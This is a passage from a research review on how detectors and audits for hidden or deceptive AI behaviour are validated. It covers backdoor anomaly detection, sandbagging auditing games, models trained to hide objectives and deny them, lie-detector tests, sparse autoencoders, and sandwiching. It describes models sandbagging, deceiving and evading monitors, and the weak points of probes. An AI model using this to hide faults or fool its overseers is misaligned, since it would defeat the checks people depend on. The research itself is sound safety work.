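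Recent work still relies mainly on backdoors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings. Their detector makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures how each one affects the model's performance on trusted examples and its confidence in its answer to a new input. If the two effects rise and fall together, the same mechanism probably produces the answers in both cases; otherwise, the detector flags the new input. The detector doesn't use activations because an attacker can craft inputs whose activations look normal.

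The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, including models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. It includes tests on images altered to fool a classifier and on images of an unfamiliar kind. The experimenters can label these images too, because they chose them.

Min and colleagues tested unmodified models with prompts designed to make them misbehave. Their monitor flagged 92–100% of prompts that used a well-known role-play template, and between 65.5% and 99% of prompts ending in a computer-optimised string of text. It also flagged harmful requests that used neither technique, catching 27% on Llama 3 and 92% on the larger Qwen model. The trusted set consisted of ordinary instructions, so these requests may have stood out because they were harmful or because they were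 unfamiliar. Testing unusual but harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) comes closer to testing on an unplanted fault in the model itself. The researchers trained a public model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for prompts on which the two models' activations still differed. Besides models with planted faults, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two Chinese models released for general use, for censorship of politically sensitive topics.

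The signal was much weaker for censorship than for backdoors. On one of the two measures, the triggers of the eight backdoored models scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 on Qwen2.5 and 0.85 on DeepSeek. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. On DeepSeek, no group relevant to censorship was in the top ten, where an auditor would look first.

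This test also relied on human and model judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any hidden behaviour, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The same model then rated how relevant each group was to each fault, and those ratings served as gold labels for the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that faults they planted themselves may be easier to find than natural ones, and that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour. They also can't tell whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately. They knew to score the detector on political topics because earlier research had examined censorship in Chinese models, so people had identified this suspected fault, too, before the detector was tested on it.

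## Whether a model trained to deceive supplies a valid label

An auditor who suspects that a released model is hiding something often can't confirm it. Researchers avoid this problem by building a model organism, which is a model they train to have a known fault or secret. The models that switched to a faulty rule for "Bob" were simple examples. In the code example, a developer might train a model to put a certain kind of flaw into the functions it writes and to deny this when asked. People who don't know the secret then examine the model, and the developer scores their conclusions. The label comes from the training record, so it can be right even if no reviewer could spot the flaw.

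But the record shows only what the developer trained the model to do. Some of the "Bob" models never learned their faulty rule, and even a model that has learned a behaviour may not be deceiving anyone by it.

### Blind tests with five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test, or auditing game, for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do by performing badly on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test and three were benign, but any of the five could have harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

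The labels in this game depended on a model's test scores, not on what it believed. Each sandbagger had a password that raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points, and the rise had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The password could not help with the questions themselves, so anyone who knew it could confirm that the model had an ability it normally didn't show.

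To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. A referee also had to find the evidence for each accusation reasonably easy to follow.

| Phase | Time allowed | What the blue team could use | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, new prompts, probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 80 person-hours | Further training on up to 16 answers from a stronger model | 2 of 5 |

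In phase one the team missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign models. In phase two they caught the sandbagging model they had missed, because training it on a single correct answer sharply raised its score. The same training sometimes raised benign models' scores too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. Flagging all five models without examining them would also have got two right.

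The most successful technique needed a gold label, the correct answer used for training, which nobody could supply for a flaw beyond every reviewer.

Taylor and colleagues tried more techniques after the blue team learned which models were which. They caution that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the team could have won. They also decline to estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

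Auditing worked better on easier targets in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and accused neither of two benign models. Anthropic's researchers had trained the saboteurs to work against the company but not to conceal it.

### A suite of 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an earlier game. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which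 gave 56 models.

The agent questions a model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model decides whether any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best added tool. That tool generates many varied openings, which the model continues as plain text.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the agent identified that behaviour in 51.3% of runs on average across tools. The average fell to 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then been penalised in training for confessing, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model a future system with a real fault would resemble,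 so they recommend testing on many kinds.

The scoring doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in the suite has a planted behaviour and the agent's task is to find it. It can also count a correct discovery as a failure. Llama had some peculiarities before anyone planted a behaviour in it, and an agent that reports one of these gets no credit.

Even the training record needs checking, because the training may not have worked. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared the suite's smaller models, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with the original Qwen3 and kept only the seven whose behaviour clearly differed. They dropped, among others, the models trained for flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all the Llama versions showed their trained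 behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, so a training recipe that works on one model may not work as well on another.

### What the label "deceptive" claims

People can check whether a model invents citations by looking them up, but calling the model deceptive also makes a claim about its beliefs and intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they identify three problems with existing examples.

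An act that looks deceptive may be only a reflex. One model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from other countries more critically, and the monitor didn't penalise this. The model may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. One could, for instance, tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries and see whether its wording changes.

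The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after an incident that the agent wants to conceal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. This would count as dishonest under MASK, although a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked four models whether such prompts were likely in real use, three judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of genuine prompts. The question itself may have biased the models toward judging prompts implausible.

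The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen" (Qwen is another company's model), and Gemini then said it was Qwen. A researcher who knows that Gemini normally gives its own name might label this a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of its new identity. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, it nearly always gave its real identity once told to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt changed Gemini's belief, so its answer was mistaken but honest. Their evidence isn't decisive, because a model that merely follows instructions might behave the same way, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end and "You are Qwen" doesn't.

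### Labels from falsehoods and written reasoning

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and judge each of them useful but insufficient.

Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would help expose deception too. But the label still depends on what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may believe that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It's also unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

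Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, its answer can be labelled deceptive with little doubt. But if researchers label every other answer honest, any unwritten deception that a detector catches counts as a false alarm. A detector that only recognises written talk of deception then gets a perfect score, and one that also catches unwritten deception scores lower. Current models appear to need written reasoning for their most sophisticated deception, but Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models might plan without writing anything down, or disguise the plans they write.

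### Beliefs implanted by training

Researchers could instead choose the belief themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate many documents in which some statement is true and train a model on them. If the model comes to believe the statement, they can train it to deny the statement and label the denial a lie.

Training a model on documents guarantees only that it has seen them. To find out whether it believes them, researchers need the same tests they would use for any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and colleagues (2025), which found that the technique implants some beliefs but not others, and fails more often with implausible ones. Training the model to hide the belief then removes the most direct evidence of it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

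In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) followed this approach. They first surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new models. Some acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. When asked to translate an English sentence into French, such a model used the feminine form, "je suis allée", even though the English contained no clue to gender.

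On unfamiliar tasks like this one, the gender models built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the implanted belief 78% of the time, and those built on the older version did so 60% of the time. Even a model that fully held the belief might score below 100%, because the tasks didn't strictly require using it. Cooney and colleagues also kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

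They used these models to test lie detectors trained on prompted lies, which are lies a model was instructed to tell. The detectors therefore aren't label-free, but they had no labels for the kind of lie they were tested on. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| What the detector used | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
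|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Activations during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The detector in the top row still partly separated trained lies from honest answers, but at the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text, it did little better than guessing. Finding a better threshold would require labelled lies from these particular models.

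A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this accuracy to having kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

They point out a circularity that no choice of test removes. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie somehow. Every lie in a test set with verified beliefs is therefore one that people can already detect in at least one setting. The test set can't include lies that leave no trace researchers know how to read, although researchers most need a detector for those lies.

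Models trained to lie may also be poor at concealing it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports tests on eight models with hidden goals, in which the researchers removed the written reasoning and asked each model whether it had responded truthfully. A probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, and the models' self-reports also scored 0.91. With false alarms held to 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and self-report caught 39%. If asking a model works as well as reading its activations, the test can't show that the probe would help against a model that lies consistently. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie often do little to hide it.

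### Natural cases and hopes of generalisation

The remaining two workarounds don't rely on planting anything. Researchers could study suspicious behaviour that arises naturally, for example when a coding agent rewrites a test so that its program passes. An agent's actions can reveal more about its beliefs than its statements in conversation. But natural cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and Smith and colleagues think it is quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in such settings.

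Researchers could also train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer deciding whether to halt a deployment because of an alarm needs some evidence that such alarms are right, and collecting that evidence requires the labelled examples that are missing.

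### How labels shift the scores of human lie detection

Research on human lies also has trouble verifying its labels, even though few people doubt that humans have beliefs and intentions. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on software that classifies statements as truthful or deceptive. It estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers in 97 datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Only 36 of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video.

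Loconte and colleagues then estimated how accuracy varies with label quality, adjusting for other differences between studies. The adjusted figures include datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths, so they aren't comparable with the overall average.

| Basis for the labels | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Researchers can verify the statements | 82.2% |
| Researchers told people to lie or be truthful, but can't verify what they said | 87.9% |
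| Plausible indirect evidence, such as a judge's decision in a trial | 77.0% |
| Weak indirect evidence, such as other people's impressions | 12.8% |

Labels alone can't credibly explain the last figure, since the software would have to be wrong about seven times in eight. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all the data with such labels came from natural online sources, and that their analysis can't fully separate the two influences.

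The second row is the closest parallel to model organisms. Someone told to lie may still draw on true memories, and someone told to be truthful may add invented details, much as a model trained to lie may come to believe what it says. Studies with these unverified labels report accuracy 5.7 points higher than studies with verified ones, even though labeling errors might be expected to lower the software's score. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instructions may separate the two groups of statements more cleanly than real lying would. If so, a lie detector's high score on model organisms isn't evidence that their labels are right, because the detector may be responding to how the researchers made the lies.

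### Rejecting methods and targeting behaviour

Even if planted faults don't settle any question about belief, they can still be used to reject methods, for example. If a technique can't find sandbagging that researchers can confirm with a password, an auditor has little reason to rely on it against a more capable model that hides its abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

This reasoning assumes that the planted case is easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think so, since narrow training changes only a small and interpretable part of what a model represents. Taylor and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since their red team trained the sandbagging in directly. The models never had to reason about it in writing, and a model that did might be easier to catch. Lie detectors have a further problem, because a model organism may not be lying. If a model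 sincerely repeats an implanted falsehood, a detector is right not to flag it, but the result is scored as a miss. Cooney and colleagues conclude that earlier negative results are as hard to interpret as the positive ones.

The other use treats the behaviour itself as the target. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting specified behaviours in current models would be useful and perhaps much more tractable than detecting strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will help auditors find harmful behaviour, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, far out of reach. For the weak hope, it may be enough to show that a model organism carries out the harmful task.

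Kane and colleagues applied a method of this kind to a fault they hadn't planted. They train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of some behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up faster. An earlier search through many prompts had found that one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code it never ran, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters on false claims about code produced 64% of the effect of full training. Training the same fraction on either of the other behaviours produced none.

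People had to think of the behaviour and supply examples of it, though no one had to decide whether Qwen believed its claims about the code. The negative labels are based on a search that found nothing, much as a function is labelled "clean" because nobody has fixed it.

Behaviour also doesn't settle whether a fault came from a harmful goal, which matters when deciding what to do about it. If a coding model writes one function with a serious security flaw, the flaw may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Cooney and colleagues argue that evidence of a harmful goal behind the flaw would give stronger grounds for expecting the model to try again. The password in Taylor and colleagues' game could confirm that a model was underperforming, but not that it had a harmful goal.

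## Discovered concepts judged by people, labels and planted features

When a coding model writes code with a serious flaw, the concepts active inside it might help explain why. For example, if a feature for deception were active, the flaw would look less like an accident. Concept discovery methods search for such features. To test these methods, researchers have to decide whether the model really uses the features a method returns, but nobody has a list of the true ones.

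### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the autoencoder's approximation x̂ of a set of activations x as

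x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z is how active that feature is. The encoder computes the z values from x, and the decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds up the results. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations per layer, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features. Standard training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

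‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero. λ sets the balance between the two.

The directions with the lowest loss are meant to be the model's own concepts, but they may not be, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has two activations. The first is 1 if a function uses pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), and the second is 1 if the function frees the same memory twice, a flaw that here occurs only in functions with pointers. The true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an autoencoder could instead learn (1, 0) and a mixture of the two, (1, 1)/√2.

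| Function | Activations | Activity, true features | Activity, mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers, no flaw | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Pointers and flaw | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Both autoencoders reconstruct every function exactly, but the one with the mixed feature has the lower loss. Its pointer feature is inactive on precisely the functions that contain the flaw, because the mixed feature replaces it there. Researchers call this feature absorption. Locatello and colleagues' theorem showed that any concept discovery method needs some assumption, but here the assumption of sparsity selects the wrong features.

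### Planted features

To measure how often autoencoders miss the true features, researchers need data whose true features they already know. Model organisms don't provide such data, because their developers know what behaviour they trained in but not which features produce it.

Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, setting the number of features and the average number active to the correct values, which a user with a real model wouldn't know. For each true direction, they found the closest learned one and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

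In a version of the data where all features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation, which would normally count as reasonably good. But one of these three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active at once, matched 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now reproduced 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three each recovered only 7–9%. A user who saw only the reconstruction scores would have had no reason to prefer TopK. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, whereas a feature for a subtle security flaw would probably be rare.

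This test needs no human labels, but it assumes that real activations have the same structure as the artificial ones. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, and argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But it might be easier in one respect, because the features of a real model may interfere with one another less. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions but only 0.02 in 2,304.

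Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created larger artificial datasets whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. Here too, good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces several known problems with autoencoders trained on language models. This is good evidence that it captures those problems, but real activations may differ in other ways.

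### Features that can be described

Researchers commonly test whether a feature found in a real language model makes sense by trying to describe it. At five minutes per feature, a person would need more than 6,000 hours to describe 73,728 features, so language models now write most of these descriptions.

In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of GPT-4o mini then receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 50%.

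This procedure replaces human labels with the assumption that a language model can write and apply a short description of any real concept. Suppose a feature activates on functions with a kind of flaw that nobody has identified. GPT-4o mini might describe it as "code that handles pointers". If that description fits all 50 functions that activate the feature and 40 of the 50 that don't, the feature scores 60%. A feature that responds only to the word "pointer" could score 100%. The test therefore penalises the kind of concept that people would most need a discovery method to find.

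### Controls with random models and random features

A high score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran autoencoders on trained Pythia models and on untrained copies with random weights. Pythia is a family of open language models, and the ones they used had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder.

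In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance, so the high scores weren't simply due to Llama accepting any description.

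One likely reason is that a random network still processes real text. If the word "pointer" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random layers will turn it into a fairly consistent pattern, which an autoencoder can isolate and a language model can describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may accurately describe this simple processing. The features of trained models may therefore be real, but a good description score isn't evidence that training produced them.

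Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how many different words activate each feature. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random copies, it was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex in later layers. This comparison needs no labels, but it assumes that abstract features respond to many words. The model fed with noise also had high entropy, so a feature can respond to many words without meaning anything.

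Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points. A third used a random encoder, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
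|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The table combines results from two autoencoder designs and several sparsity settings. On the description test, features kept near their random starting values averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

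Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders depends largely on the version whose directions stay near their starting points. That version can still learn a good deal, because its encoder trains freely and each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on both tests in the table, so these tests do detect some of what training adds. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

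### Matching features to labelled concepts

Another way to test features is to compare them with categories that people have labelled. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, does this with a test called sparse probing. For a category such as favourable reviews, researchers find the feature whose average activity differs most between examples in the category and examples outside it, then train a simple classifier on that feature alone.

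Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on people's professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. At one sparsity setting, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with directions fixed at random both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The one with a random encoder reached 0.65, while guessing would give 0.50. The researchers explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a category by chance.

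This test uses labels both to choose the feature and to score it, and it covers only categories that somebody has labelled. A perfect feature for an unknown type of security flaw would not improve an autoencoder's score.

### Changing a feature and observing the model

A feature could match a category perfectly without affecting what the model does, so researchers also change features and observe the model's behaviour.

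The editing scores in the table come from the RAVEL test. The researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The test needs labelled facts, partly to learn which features to replace. Random directions can achieve part of the effect, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model uses those features as separate concepts.

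Steering is a simpler intervention, in which researchers push a model's activations towards a concept and rate how well its replies express that concept. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used the same benchmark's concept ratings on Gemma 2 9B and found that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. These ratings measure how useful the features are for control, and a method could score well without identifying the model's own concepts. The ratings also require a name for each concept.

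*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) names each direction in the model's activations after a token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and uses the model's own reports as the check. For each token, the method calculates how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token immediately or later, then averages over 1,000 prompts to get one direction.

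In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced this activity with equally strong activity in the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

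The researchers then tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activations. They recorded the activations when they asked the model to talk about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part built from 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

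Some of this agreement follows from the method, which defines the directions by their effect on the model's words. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers inserted a concept such as lightning while the model read a prompt saying a thought might have been implanted in it. The model named the concept at the point in its answer where it reported what it had detected, instead of starting to write about it.

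These experiments add validation without a human judge, but they assume that only what a model can report matters. In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can show that a model has detected a bug in code it reads, but a type of flaw that nobody has named would at best appear under a general word such as "bug".

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

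People can also learn an unnamed concept from examples and then try to use it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess, using a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

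They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, hoping to find ideas the program had learned late in training. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen line of play with those along lines AlphaZero had rated lower. They looked for a sparse vector whose product with the activations was higher along the chosen line at every step. For plans that aimed to avoid something, they reversed the comparison. The method needs no human labels because AlphaZero's own ratings provide the contrast.

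Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them for teachability. For each vector, they found other positions that fitted it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more from positions that fitted the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

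The researchers then filtered for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's games produce, and then from patterns in those that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is reliable only if the concepts people know show up in their games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely have a chance to play it.

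Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. They randomly assigned puzzles to the rounds before and after the teaching, so the later ones weren't systematically easier.

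| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of about seven. That would still be some evidence of improvement, but the researchers are right to call the study only a proof of concept.

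It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although the researchers think this less likely with such experienced players. They could have helped to separate this effect from learning the particular concepts by teaching another group with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program.

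One of the concepts shows why names can be a poor test. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept, so a language model trying to describe the concept might have given it a low score. But the grandmaster went from solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

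The test still uses gold labels, because a solution counts as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move. An equally good alternative would count as a mistake, so the test shows that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, not necessarily that they played better. The labels are credible because the rules of chess determine who wins, and AlphaZero's results show that it is stronger than people. Those results are an external check on its play as a whole, but not on every move or concept. Playing out each position many times from both the grandmaster's move and AlphaZero's would test the individual choices more directly.

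Chess has objective results, a rating system, a long record of human play to compare new ideas with, and experts good enough to learn from a superhuman player's examples. Few other tasks have all of these advantages. In software security, researchers could train reviewers on functions that activate an unnamed feature, then count how many more flaws the reviewers find. A working attack could confirm some of these flaws, much as a win confirms good play. But if no attack worked, the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewers had learned to recognise a real flaw or a meaningless pattern.

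## Weaker overseers standing in for humans

Researchers could easily check whether trainee reviewers had learned to recognise a real flaw if some specialists already knew which functions were flawed. They would keep the specialists' answers from the trainees and use them only for scoring. Like everyone on a superhuman task, the trainees could then consult a capable model but not look up the answer. In several experiments with this design, a weaker overseer, either a non-expert or a small model, stands in for the best human experts.

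### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed one version in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. In her example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model. The model's training data includes more medical research than any doctor has read, but also a great deal of nonsense. The non-experts may use any technique that doesn't involve doctors or medical literature. Once they are satisfied, doctors judge the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the technique and try again. The aim is a technique that works the first time, because no experts could check the result on a superhuman task.

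In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering either exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story question, which was too little time to read the story. Existing gold labels replaced the experts.

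| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. The labels were used to score the results, and participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a major difficulty of real oversight, which is knowing when a technique is reliable enough to use. The feedback may not have helped much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. On each task, the researchers excluded one of the five participants for scoring far above the others without help, at 84% and 89%, because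 someone who outperforms the model can't stand in for a non-expert. Identifying these participants also required labels.

The participants' confidence was a poor substitute for labels. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Without the gold labels, the group would have had no sign of this overconfidence.

### Small models supervising large ones

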